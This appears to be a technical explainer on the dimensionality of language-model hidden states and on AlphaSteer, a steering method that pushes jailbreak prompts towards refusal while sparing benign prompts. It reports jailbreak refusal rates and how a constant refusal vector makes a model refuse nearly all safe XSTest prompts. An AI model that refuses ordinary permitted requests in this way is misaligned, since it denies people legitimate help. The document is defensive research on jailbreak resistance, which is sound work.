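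Pooling tasks can also exaggerate the difference between refusing and answering. Maskey and colleagues found that the centroids of over-refused and answered prompts were consistently closer together within individual tasks than when they pooled all the tasks. They attribute the larger pooled distance to mixing different geometries, which can also put differences between tasks into a refusal direction.

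Subtracting a mean also removes a direction that an edit may need to account for. The two translation prompts differ only in the second coordinate, so their centred rank is 1. Their uncentred rank is 2, because both also have a large component along the first coordinate. An edit acts on the whole hidden state, so the benign subspace has to include the direction of the centroid. Centring makes no difference in the pooled example because its centroid is the origin.

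### The directions that a variance threshold discards

An 80% threshold on the pooled example keeps only the first coordinate, so both translation prompts become (4, 0, 0, 0). If the model answered one and refused the other, the reduced data would no longer contain the difference between them. A 95% threshold keeps a second component, but the second and third coordinates have equal variance, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The reduced data might keep the differences within translation and lose those within sentiment, or the reverse.

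Saglam and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, using abstracts from one scientific field at a time. Every singular value was positive, so the hidden states formally spanned all d dimensions, but often fewer than 10% of the components explained 90% of the variance. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, that is fewer than 410 components.

They then read the physics abstracts that varied most along the smaller components and found vocabulary specific to subfields, such as condensed matter or particle physics. The leading components seemed to encode that a text was about physics, while the smaller ones seemed to encode the subfield. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they inspected the abstracts by hand and reported no error rate. But it makes it risky to treat every component below a variance threshold as noise.

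Some small components are surely noise. Variance measures how much the sampled prompts differ along a direction, but it doesn't measure how strongly later layers respond to that direction. A component with a tiny share of the variance could determine whether the model refuses, or it could have no effect on the output. To find out, we have to change the hidden state along that direction and observe what the model does.

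### How the number of prompts limits the count

N centred points span at most N − 1 dimensions. The example has only two translation prompts, so their rank is 1, as it would be for any two distinct prompts. Six frames in the extended set of Maskey and colleagues have 186 benign prompts each, so the centred rank of each of those tasks can't exceed 185, even in a model with 4,096 dimensions. The other three measures can't exceed the rank, so the same limit applies to them. Comparing the dimension of two groups is therefore fair only if they have the same number of prompts or the researcher corrects for the difference.

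Large samples have the opposite problem. Adding one prompt, the arithmetic question at (3, 0, 0, 4), to the example's benign sample raises the rank from 3 to 4, the dimension of the whole space. No unused direction remains, even though the participation ratio rises only from 1.13 to 1.43.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reached this limit in *Gradient Immunity*, using hidden states from two models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. As they added texts, the matrix of stacked hidden states approached full rank, and some directions remained exactly unused only with tens of texts or fewer. That is far fewer texts than the N − 1 rule would suggest if each text contributed one hidden state. This is probably because every token contributed one, in which case 40 texts of 100 tokens would supply 4,000 hidden states.

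The exact rank thus mostly reflects the sample size when there are few hidden states, and the model's width when there are many. The participation ratio is less sensitive to tiny variances, but small samples bias it downwards. Chun and colleagues derive an approximation for this bias. When a researcher records every coordinate, as is normal for a language model, it reduces to

1 / measured ≈ 1 / N + 1 / true

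The approximation assumes that N and the true dimension are both large and that the centred hidden states have similar lengths. If the true participation ratio is 50, a sample of 50 prompts gives an estimate of about 25, and a sample of 483 gives about 45.

The bias arises because the calculation compares each prompt with itself. The denominator, the sum of squared eigenvalues, equals an average of squared inner products over all pairs of hidden states, including each state paired with itself. The products from these self-pairs are large and make up a greater share of the total in a small sample, so they inflate the denominator and lower the ratio. Chun and colleagues correct both the numerator and the denominator by averaging only over distinct prompts. In a simulation with a true dimension of 50, their corrected ratio came close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

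They also applied it to the last-token hidden states of a Llama 3 model with 4,096 dimensions, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. They measured each language separately and averaged the results, so differences between languages did not add to the dimension count. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected participation ratio was much too low, but it followed the same pattern across layers, rising towards the middle of the model and then falling. Saglam and colleagues describe the Llama models as most compressed in the middle layers, which seems to be the opposite pattern. The two studies used different texts and measures, so it is unclear whether they conflict. Neither curve alone is a good basis for choosing which layer to edit.

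### Whether one vector can stand for a task

A single direction is enough to tell two tasks apart if their centroids are far enough from each other, but that doesn't show whether a single vector can make a model perform a task. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) tested this in Llama-3-8B with 3,096 tasks in *One Task Vector is not Enough*.

The instructions came from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and model-written answers. A large language model selected those that could support at least 30 different inputs with verifiable outputs, and two models produced 30 input-output pairs for each. The tasks range from classifying topics to rewriting sentences in a particular style.

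For each test, Tikhonov and colleagues gave the model seven pairs in a format such as "big -> small" and recorded the hidden state at the final arrow, called the task vector. They then presented a new input and an arrow without any examples, replaced the hidden state at that arrow with the task vector, and let the model continue. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 10, separately for format and correctness. They repeated the procedure ten times per task with different examples.

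On 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, vectors from layer 15 of the model's 32 worked best on average. Even these had a mean correctness score below 3 out of 10. The vectors did better than no intervention, but worse than leaving the seven examples in the prompt.

The average hides large differences between tasks. A single vector was enough to make the model translate a sentence into French, choose the category of a topic or turn a statement into a command. It failed on labelling the parts of speech in a sentence, where the model just repeated the sentence. The model did attempt the labelling when the prompt contained the seven examples, so it could recognise the task. The vectors also scored consistently higher for format than for correctness, as the model often gave the right kind of answer but got it wrong.

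Tikhonov and colleagues suspected that complex tasks consist of several subtasks, each with its own vector. To test this, they had the model turn descriptions of cars into JSON records with fields for colour, city and model. They compared one task vector, inserted at the arrow, with a series of vectors taken from the matching positions in an example's answer. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token over 100 test cases.

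| Token to predict | No intervention | One task vector | Vectors from matching positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Field name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Field name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector had almost no effect, while the matching vectors raised every probability considerably. The matching vectors did more than copy the example's answer. In one case, the hidden state just before "green" in an example led the model to write "red", the colour of the new car. That hidden state seems to have carried an instruction to give the colour next.

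The comparison favours the matching vectors, because the researchers inserted each one immediately before the token it was meant to help predict, whereas they inserted the single vector only once, at the start. Timing could therefore explain part of the difference. However, for one car they tried the hidden state from every position of the example's answer at every position of the new answer, and the state from the arrow never produced the correct next token. This makes timing a less likely explanation, though one car is a very small test. All the results come from one model, and the scores for the 3,096 tasks depend on another language model's judgement.

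The success or failure of a task vector doesn't measure the dimension of a task. A task vector is a complete hidden state, so inserting it replaces all 4,096 coordinates at once. Its success with French translation shows that one point can trigger the task, but not that translation prompts vary along one direction. Its failure with the car records shows that the model uses different hidden states at different points in its answer, but the last-token hidden states for that task could still vary along only a few dimensions.

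One vector may therefore be enough to push a model towards a simple task, but protecting the task from other edits also requires the directions along which its prompts differ from one another. The number of tasks matters too, because the centroids of 3,096 tasks could span as many as 3,095 dimensions, about three quarters of the 4,096 available in Llama-3-8B, before counting any variation within a task. Tikhonov and colleagues did not measure how many dimensions the centroids actually span.

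## Intrinsic dimension and why it understates the space a task occupies

A circle lies in a plane, so it has two linear dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because one number, the angle, locates any point on it. The intrinsic dimension of a set of hidden states is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold, a possibly curved surface, near which they lie. Circles seem to occur in real models. Doimo and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models represented days and months in circular patterns.

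Most estimates of intrinsic dimension for language models are between 5 and 40, in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Even if these estimates are accurate, they don't imply that a task leaves almost every direction free for editing.

### The TwoNN estimator

Most studies estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring hidden states. The simplest method, TwoNN, uses only the distances from each state to its two nearest neighbours. Laio, Facco and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*.

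Suppose that the hidden states lie at random, with constant density, on a flat d-dimensional surface. For one of them, let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Exactly one other hidden state is closer than r₂, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the d-dimensional ball of radius r₂. The volume of a ball grows with the d-th power of its radius, so the chance that this neighbour is within r₂/μ of the centre is (1/μ)ᵈ. This is also the chance that the ratio r₂/r₁ is at least μ. The ratio therefore has the distribution function

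F(μ) = 1 − μ⁻ᵈ, for μ ≥ 1

In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume is near its edge, so r₁ is usually almost as large as r₂ and the ratio is close to 1. The formula doesn't depend on the density, which can vary across the surface as long as it is roughly constant around each hidden state out to the second neighbour.

Differentiating F gives the probability density dμ⁻ᵈ⁻¹. If we treat the ratios μ₁ to μ_N of N hidden states as independent, their log-likelihood is

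N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln μᵢ

Its derivative with respect to d is zero when N/d = Σ ln μᵢ, so the estimate is

d̂ = N / Σ ln μᵢ

For example, if four hidden states have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.20 and 1.40, the logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.182 and 0.336. These add up to 0.663, so the estimate d̂ is 4 / 0.663 ≈ 6.0. The standard error is roughly d̂/√N, or about 3 here. With 186 prompts it would be about 7% of the estimate, though the true error is likely to be larger because nearby hidden states share neighbours.

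Some studies fit a line instead. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) explain in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* that the distribution function implies −ln(1 − F) = d ln μ. A researcher can therefore sort the ratios, set F to i/N for the i-th smallest, and estimate d as the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin. The largest ratio must be left out because its F is 1, which makes the logarithm infinite. The other three ratios in the example give a slope of 7.4. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) discards more of the largest ratios, with a trimming factor of 0.1, to limit the effect of outliers. TwoNN estimates in two papers may therefore come from different calculations, although the results should differ much less with thousands of prompts.

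### Using more neighbours

The same argument works for the k-th neighbour. The k − 1 closer neighbours lie at random in a ball of radius r_k, so each ratio r_k/r_j contains information about d. The k-neighbour maximum-likelihood estimator averages the logarithms of these ratios over all neighbours and all hidden states, then inverts the result. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, write it as

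d̂ = [ (1 / (N(k − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ ln(r_k(i) / r_j(i)) ]⁻¹

where i runs over the hidden states and j from 1 to k − 1. With k = 2, this is TwoNN. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) prefers a larger k for language models because the estimate then varies much less in high dimensions.

Gride, short for Generalized Ratios Intrinsic Dimension Estimator, goes back to one ratio per hidden state but takes it from more distant neighbours: μ = r₂ₖ/rₖ. The probability density of this ratio is

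d(μᵈ − 1)ᵏ⁻¹ / (B(k, k) μ^(d(2k − 1) + 1))

where B is the beta function, which here only makes the probabilities add up to 1. For k = 1, the expression reduces to the TwoNN density. For larger k, no formula gives the best d, so a computer searches for the value that maximises the likelihood. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) shows that the curves for different dimensions overlap less as k grows, which makes the dimensions easier to tell apart.

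The main benefit of Gride is control over scale. To estimate dimension at larger distances with TwoNN, a researcher has to rerun it on half or a quarter of the data, because neighbours are further apart in a smaller sample. With Gride, the researcher can raise k instead and keep every hidden state.

### Noise, scale and small samples

Noise makes the estimated dimension depend on the scale at which it is measured. A sheet of paper looks two-dimensional from a distance, but it is three-dimensional at distances smaller than its thickness. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2021), the paper that introduced Gride, demonstrates this with 50,000 noisy points from a two-dimensional surface. When the distance between neighbours was about the size of the noise, the estimate was 2.85. The estimate settled near 2 at larger distances, and Gride reached that value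 at smaller distances than TwoNN did on subsamples.

Researchers therefore plot the estimate against k and look for a plateau. However, larger neighbourhoods require the density to be constant, and the surface flat, over a longer distance. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) describes a trade-off in which TwoNN is more likely to meet the density condition and Gride is more robust to noise. Valeriani and colleagues found that the density in their own data was roughly constant out to the sixth neighbour on average. That is enough for TwoNN, but Gride with k = 32 uses the 64th neighbour.

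Small samples cause trouble because a point's nearest neighbours may be far away. Suppose N hidden states fill a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 evenly. About Nrᵈ of them lie within a distance r of the centre, so the nearest one is about N^(−1/d) from the centre. With 186 prompts and a dimension of 20, that distance is 0.77. Using 5,000 prompts reduces it only to 0.65, and reducing it to 0.1 would require 10²⁰ prompts.

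Over such distances, the surface may bend and the density may change. Many neighbourhoods also extend past the edge of the data, where there are no hidden states. More distant neighbours are then further away than the formula predicts, so the ratios are too large and the estimate is too low. Small samples therefore tend to give underestimates when the dimension is high.

Many task prompts are nearly identical, which causes another problem. If two prompts differ by one unimportant word, r₁ may be tiny and the ratio very large. A single ratio of 100 adds as much to the sum of logarithms as 48 ratios of 1.10. Exact duplicates make r₁ zero and the ratio infinite. A researcher who builds prompts from templates should remove duplicates first and check whether a few pairs dominate the result.

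### How the estimate changes through the layers

Valeriani and colleagues tracked the TwoNN estimate across the layers of transformers trained on protein sequences and images. They represented each input by the average of its tokens' hidden states. In protein models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the estimate peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the network, then fell to between 5 and 7. The image models also had an early peak. Before training, the profile was flat. They also looked briefly at a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and found a more complicated profile with three peaks.

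In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) extended the work to five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters and 4,096-dimensional hidden states. They took 20-token extracts from books, web text and Wikipedia, recorded the last token's hidden state, and ran Gride on 10,000 extracts at a time. The estimates of intrinsic dimension were on the order of 10. In four of the models, a high-dimensional phase started around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Doubling or halving k hardly changed how the estimates varied across layers.

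The peak was absent in untrained models and much lower when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words in the texts, so it seems to depend on something the models learned about language, not just on the architecture.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) examined six smaller models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The TwoNN estimates peaked between 19.2 and 22.1 in the middle layers, although the models' widths ranged from 768 to 2,048 dimensions. The maximum-likelihood estimates were somewhat higher, peaking between 23.1 and 29.8. Mabrok divided the TwoNN peaks by the widths and concluded that the hidden states occupy only 1 to 3% of the space.

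The peaks are very similar, but part of the similarity may come from the method. Mabrok used the same source of text and about 1,800 hidden states per layer for every model, so the same sampling errors could affect all six. The sample included every token position in each passage, so a token's nearest neighbours could come from the same passage. None of the passages was a prompt to do a particular task.

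In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) used inputs closer to task prompts. They gave 28 open models multiple-choice questions and simple templated problems, and estimated the dimension of the last token's vectors with all three methods. Most estimates were between 5 and 37, in models with widths of 768 to 4,096. The rise and fall was clearest in the updates computed by the feed-forward components. The estimates changed more gradually in the hidden states, which are the running sums that steering changes.

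*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) gives a reason for caution about the rise. In the early layers of the models it examines, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards 1 and raises the estimated dimension. For instance, distances of 1.0 and 1.2 imply a dimension of about 5.5. Adding 4 to both raises the implied dimension to about 25.

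The higher estimates could still be right, because new directions of variation would also push hidden states apart. But a peak alone can't show whether the new variation relates to meaning or is just scatter. The result for shuffled text suggests that at least some of it depends on the structure of language.

The peak isn't universal either. Zhang and colleagues found a lower dimension in the middle layers while a model was solving school mathematics problems. They recorded hidden states from individual steps of the solutions, so their sample mixed different stages of the model's answers. The profile evidently depends on the recorded tokens as well as the model.

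| Study | What each vector represents | Estimator | Width | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues, protein models | A whole sequence, averaged | TwoNN | 480–2,560 | Peaks of 20–32 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Last token of a 20-token extract | Gride | 4,096 | Order of 10 |
| Mabrok | Every token of a passage | TwoNN | 768–2,048 | Peaks of 19–22 |
| Joshi and colleagues | Last token of a question | All three | 768–4,096 | Mostly 5–37, across layers |

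### The effect of the task and the prompt

The estimate also changes with the task. Joshi and colleagues found a sharp peak for COPA, which asks the model to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and a flatter profile for the science questions in MMLU. They also found that adding worked examples to the prompt usually lowered the dimension at the last layer.

In the middle of the network, examples in the prompt can instead raise the intrinsic dimension. On MMLU, Doimo and colleagues measured a peak of 14 in Llama-3-8B when the prompt contained only the question, and 16.5 when five examples preceded it. Fine-tuning the model raised the peak to 21 with no examples in the prompt.

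Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, disagree with Doimo and colleagues about fine-tuning. They tested four models on eight data sets, with 5,000 prompts per data set to keep the TwoNN estimates stable. Fine-tuned models generally had lower intrinsic dimensions than models given examples in the prompt. This held for Llama-3-8B on MMLU, which Doimo and colleagues had also tested.

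Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Doimo and colleagues used Gride with k = 16 and examples from the question's own subject, while Janapati and Ji drew examples at random. The length of fine-tuning may also matter, because Janapati and Ji found that the dimension sometimes fell at first but generally rose with further training. Without a direct comparison, we cannot tell which difference is responsible.

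Janapati and Ji also tried up to 20 examples per prompt. The dimension fluctuated or rose until about 5 to 10 examples, then levelled off or fell. They suspected that shared examples had made the prompts artificially similar, but the plateau remained when no two prompts had an example in common. Their preferred explanation, which they did not test directly, is that more examples make the task clearer to the model and so bring the hidden states for different inputs closer together.

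### Why a low estimate does not leave most directions free

Consider hidden states in 4,096 dimensions that depend on one number t between 0 and 2π:

h(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 2048t, sin 2048t)

These points form a closed curve, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. But if t takes all values equally often, every coordinate has a variance of 0.5 and no two coordinates are correlated. The rank and the participation ratio are both 4,096. By Mabrok's calculation, the curve would occupy 0.02% of the space, yet it varies equally in every direction and leaves none free. (TwoNN would return about 1 only with tens of thousands of points. With a few hundred, most points would have no close neighbour along the curve, and the estimate would be well above 1.)

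The intrinsic dimension can't exceed the rank, because a surface inside an r-dimensional subspace can be described with at most r coordinates. An accurate estimate of 20 therefore means that the hidden states vary along at least 20 linear directions, but it doesn't set an upper limit.

Real hidden states are surely less extreme than this curve, but the gap between the two kinds of dimension still appears large. In the abstracts that Saglam and colleagues studied, capturing 90% of the variance could take up to about 400 directions, compared with intrinsic dimensions in the tens or below. The comparison is rough because the studies used different texts and models.

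The gap matters for steering because a direction that leads off the surface at one point can run along it at another. On the unit circle, a small step along the first coordinate starting at (1, 0) leaves the circle, because the circle runs vertically there. At (0, 1), the same step follows the circle and changes the angle. If the angle encoded a month, adding one fixed vector to every prompt's hidden state would leave the month roughly unchanged for prompts near (1, 0) and change it for prompts near (0, 1).

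Mabrok reports that the surfaces are almost flat within small neighbourhoods, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because any smooth surface looks flat from close enough. For a fixed vector, the surface's total turn across all the prompts the vector will affect is what matters.

Clusters widen the gap between the two counts even without curvature. In the four-dimensional example, translation prompts differ along the second coordinate and sentiment prompts along the third. If the researcher collects thousands of prompts for each task, spread evenly between that task's two original prompts, nearly every prompt has both of its nearest neighbours in its own task, so TwoNN returns about 1. The prompts still span three directions, one for each task and one for the gap between the tasks. Moving the two clusters further apart would leave the TwoNN estimate unchanged.

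Neighbour methods mostly measure the spread within task clusters. Pooled principal components have almost the opposite bias and mostly measure the spread between clusters, because the gap between tasks dominates the variance.

This holds for TwoNN only if each cluster has enough members. In the original example, with two prompts per task, each prompt's nearest neighbour is 2 away and its second-nearest is in the other task, about 8.12 away. The ratio is 4.06 for all four prompts, so the estimate is 0.71, which is not a meaningful dimension. Gride needs larger clusters. With k = 32 and 186 prompts per task, a prompt's 64 nearest neighbours make up about a third of its task.

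With more tasks, a pooled estimate can understate the dimension of the space they occupy by much more. Suppose twelve tasks each vary along 20 straight directions, and no two tasks share any of them. With enough prompts, a neighbour method applied to all the tasks together returns about 20, but the hidden states span 240 directions within the tasks, plus up to 11 more between the centroids.

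## Edits confined to directions that benign prompts do not use

Twelve tasks that span 251 directions would leave more than 3,800 of the 4,096 in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct unused. Adding a steering vector from these unused directions still shifts the hidden state of every benign prompt, so benign prompts may not behave as before. The edit leaves them unchanged only if its size depends on the prompt and is zero for benign ones. Sheng and colleagues designed AlphaSteer to meet this condition. It did little harm on their own benchmarks but had larger side effects in an independent test.

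### What an edit reads and what it writes

In the four-dimensional example, the benign sample uses the first three coordinates and leaves the fourth at zero. Suppose an engineer adds the constant vector (0, 0, 0, 3) to every hidden state. This vector is perpendicular to the hidden states of all four benign prompts, but adding it moves the first translation prompt from (4, 1, 0, 0) to (4, 1, 0, 3). Later layers then receive the same hidden state for this prompt as they would for the unedited harmful request.

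Adding a vector perpendicular to the benign directions leaves a hidden state's components along those directions unchanged, but it also adds a new component that later layers respond to. A refusal vector is added to cause this response.

A linear map can avoid the problem. It replaces h with

h′ = h + αΔh

where Δ is a d × d matrix. The simplest such matrix is Δ = rnᵀ, which gives Δh = (n·h)r. This edit reads the direction n, because n·h determines how large the edit is, and it writes the direction r. If n is perpendicular to every benign hidden state, n·h is zero for all of them and the edit adds nothing, whatever r is. The written direction can even lie inside the benign subspace. With n = (0, 0, 0, 1) and r = (1, 0, 0, 0), the edit moves the harmful request along the first coordinate, which benign prompts use most, and still leaves the benign sample alone.

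An edit that is exactly zero on benign prompts stays zero when an engineer steers several layers. If the edit at one layer adds nothing, the next layer receives its usual input, so the edit there adds nothing either. The model's output is then identical to the unedited model's.

This restriction prevents the edit from using any information in the benign directions. If the hidden state of a harmful request lay entirely inside the benign subspace, no map of this kind could change it.

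### Deriving AlphaSteer

Let H_b be a matrix with one column for each benign prompt's hidden state. The edit must satisfy ΔH_b = 0, which means that every row of Δ is perpendicular to every benign hidden state. To find the directions that meet this condition, Sheng and colleagues form the uncentred second-moment matrix

M = H_b H_bᵀ

which is the sum of hhᵀ over the benign prompts. For any direction x,

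xᵀMx = Σ (x·hᵢ)²

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it is zero only if x is perpendicular to every benign hidden state. H_b and M therefore have the same unused directions. M is convenient to work with because it is d × d however many prompts the engineer collects.

The next step is to compute the eigenvectors of M. The eigenvalue of a unit eigenvector u is Σ (u·hᵢ)², the total squared amount that benign prompts have along u. Sheng and colleagues put the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero into the columns of a matrix Û and form the projection

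P = ÛÛᵀ

P keeps the part of a hidden state that lies in the null space and removes the rest, so PH_b = 0. Any matrix of the form Δ = AP therefore satisfies ΔH_b = 0.

That leaves A free to produce refusals. Let H_m contain the hidden states of malicious prompts, and let R contain one copy of the refusal vector r for each of them. Sheng and colleagues choose A to minimise

‖APH_m − R‖² + γ‖AP‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term is small when the edit adds roughly r to each malicious prompt. The second penalises large entries, so that the map does not fit peculiarities of the training prompts. Setting the derivative with respect to A to zero gives

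A(PH_mH_mᵀP + γP) = RH_mᵀP

and therefore

A = RH_mᵀP(PH_mH_mᵀP + γP)⁺

The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. The matrix in brackets has no ordinary inverse because P sets all protected directions to zero. The pseudoinverse inverts the matrix within the null space and maps the protected directions to zero.

The result simplifies further than the paper takes it. Every column of R is the same vector r, so AP always has the form rwᵀ for a single vector w in the null space, and the edit becomes

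h′ = h + α(w·h)r

AlphaSteer therefore always edits the hidden state along the same direction. It learns a linear probe, w, that is fitted to output 1 on malicious prompts and is unaffected by the protected directions. Sheng and colleagues say the edit takes about d² operations per layer, but in this form it takes only about 2d.

How far the edit pushes a prompt depends on the score w·h, which has no upper or lower limit. The edit pushes a prompt with a score of 1.5 more strongly towards refusal than a typical malicious prompt, and it pushes a prompt with a negative score away from refusal. Threshold-triggered steering instead applies either a fixed push or none.

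### Why the matrix must be uncentred

Suppose every hidden state in the four-dimensional example had 5 added to its fourth coordinate. The covariance matrix of the benign sample would still be diag(16, 0.5, 0.5, 0), because subtracting the centroid removes the offset. An engineer who relied on this matrix would conclude that the fourth coordinate is unused and let the edit read it.

The harmful request would now be at (4, 1, 0, 8), so w would be (0, 0, 0, 1/8). But every benign prompt has 5 in the fourth coordinate and would receive 5/8 of the full push. The uncentred matrix, divided by the number of prompts, is diag(16, 0.5, 0.5, 25). The 25 shows that benign prompts use the fourth coordinate heavily.

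The covariance matrix would be safe if the edit also subtracted the benign centroid μ, making its score w·(h − μ). Benign prompts would then all score zero, and the harmful request's score would still differ from theirs by 3. The uncentred version excludes at most one more direction. This hardly matters in 4,096 dimensions, but in the shifted example that direction is the only one left.

### The edit in four dimensions

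Without the offset, the only free direction is the fourth coordinate, where the harmful request has the value 3. Without regularisation, the edit must give this request a score of 1, so w = (0, 0, 0, 1/3). All four benign prompts score zero. The unsampled arithmetic question, at (3, 0, 0, 4), scores 4/3, so the edit pushes it towards refusal more strongly than it pushes the harmful request.

An engineer who treated the two small eigenvalues of 0.5 as zero would protect only the first coordinate. The unprotected part of the harmful request would then be (0, 1, 0, 3), with a squared length of 10. The smallest w that gives a score of 1 would be (0, 0.1, 0, 0.3), and the edit would now affect translation.

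| Prompt | Score, three directions protected | Score, one direction protected | Coverage by the three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, first | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Translation, second | 0 | −0.1 | 1 |
| Sentiment, both | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful request | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Arithmetic question | 1.33 | 1.2 | 0.36 |

The leak averages to zero over the two translation prompts, so an engineer who checked only the translation centroid would miss it. Regularisation does not remove the leak, because with a single malicious prompt it shrinks every score by the same factor, which a larger α would undo.

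The last column gives the coverage, the share of a hidden state's squared length that lies inside the benign subspace. For the arithmetic question, it is 3² / (3² + 4²) = 9/25 = 0.36, and for the harmful request, 17/26 ≈ 0.65. Coverage sets a limit on the score:

|w·h| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖h‖ √(1 − coverage)

A prompt with a coverage of 1 always scores zero. A prompt with low coverage can have a large score, but the score will be small if the uncovered part points away from w. Here the uncovered parts of the arithmetic question and the harmful request point in the same direction, which is the worst case.

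Adding the arithmetic question to the benign sample would protect the question from the edit, but it would leave no free direction, so the edit could no longer move the harmful request. Real benign samples also leave no direction entirely free, so AlphaSteer needs a cut-off below which it treats eigenvalues as zero.

### AlphaSteer in practice

Sheng and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT. They report 14,000 benign prompts, but the sources they list add up to 14,900: 10,000 from Alpaca, 4,000 from Coconot (a data set about when models should decline to answer) and 900 mathematics problems. They took the hidden state of each prompt's last token.

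Hidden states from so many prompts probably span the whole space, so Sheng and colleagues treated the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero. In the Llama model, this protects about 1,640 of the 4,096 directions. Benign prompts use the other 2,460 or so only a little, so the edit is small for these prompts but not exactly zero.

For the refusal vector, they collected 720 malicious prompts and took the difference in means between those the model refused and those it answered. They fitted the map on 2,000 malicious prompts, including those 720, and steered the middle layers. The tests used 100 other harmful questions, each disguised by seven jailbreak methods absent from the training prompts.

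Sheng and colleagues also added the same refusal vector to every prompt. Comparing the two edits isolates the effect of reading, because both write the same direction. The table gives their utility score, which is the mean of four percentages: safe XSTest prompts answered, wins against the unedited model on general instructions (50 for the unedited model), and correct answers to 100 questions each from the mathematics sets MATH and GSM8K.

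| Model | Unedited | Constant refusal vector | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

The unedited models refused roughly 20 to 50% of the jailbreak prompts. The constant vector raised this to almost all of them, and AlphaSteer raised it to 92 to 98%. But with the constant vector, the Llama model answered only 4% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 91.2% with AlphaSteer and 92.4% with no edit. So nearly all the damage from the constant vector came from applying it to prompts that did not need it.

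Llama's scores on XSTest and on general instructions fell by one to two points each, and three more correct answers out of 100 on GSM8K offset most of that loss. The small rise in its average therefore isn't evidence that the edit improved the model.

The construction also covers only the type of hidden state in the benign sample. If an engineer applies the edit to other prompt tokens or to generated tokens, the derivation does not guarantee that the score stays near zero there. The benchmark results suggest that this caused no serious problems on these tasks.

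### Choosing the cut-off

Sheng and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues of M and found that the values fell steeply and soon came close to zero. They take this as a sign that a null space may exist. A test of five cut-offs on the Llama model is more useful evidence, because the steep fall doesn't show where to put the cut-off.

| Share of eigenvalues treated as zero | Directions protected | Jailbreaks refused | Average utility | GSM8K |
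|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,686 | 82% | 67.4 | 81 |
| 30% | 2,867 | 92% | 67.3 | 80 |
| 60% | 1,638 | 92% | 67.3 | 84 |
| 90% | 410 | 98% | 63.4 | 78 |
| 99% | 41 | 99% | 42.1 | 33 |

Safety and utility change little between 30% and 60%. At 99%, the edit protects 41 directions, about twice the intrinsic dimension near 20 that some studies report, and utility collapses. Using such an estimate as the number of directions to protect would have ruined the model's arithmetic.

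At 90%, the edit protects 410 directions, roughly the number that captured 90% of the variance in the abstracts that Saglam and colleagues studied. Average utility still falls by almost four points, so directions with a small share of the variance matter for benign prompts, at least collectively.

In the first row, the edit could read only the 410 directions that benign prompts use least, yet it raised the share of refused jailbreaks from about 49% to 82%. So those directions carry a good deal of information that distinguishes jailbreaks from benign prompts.

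Sheng and colleagues chose the cut-off and the layers by plotting the length of the added vector for benign and malicious prompts. The two distributions were further apart in deeper layers and at higher cut-offs. This criterion is sensible because it directly measures the size of the edit. But a higher cut-off also exposes more benign directions to the edit, and the table shows that utility can fall even as the separation improves.

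### Coverage of prompts outside the sample

Coverage measures how well the benign sample represents a new prompt. With 1,638 protected directions, the average coverage of benign test prompts in the Llama model was between 0.959 and 0.993, depending on the layer. Because coverage uses squared lengths, a value of 0.959 still leaves about 20% of a hidden state's length outside the protected subspace.

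Sheng and colleagues tested how well the subspace covers a subject missing from the sample, like arithmetic in the example, by removing all the mathematics data. The average coverage of mathematics prompts fell from 0.97 to 0.92, so the share of their length outside the subspace rose from about 17% to 28%.

| Model | Test | Unedited | AlphaSteer | AlphaSteer without mathematics data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
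| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 45 | 46 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 81 | 84 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH | 67 | 65 | 64 |
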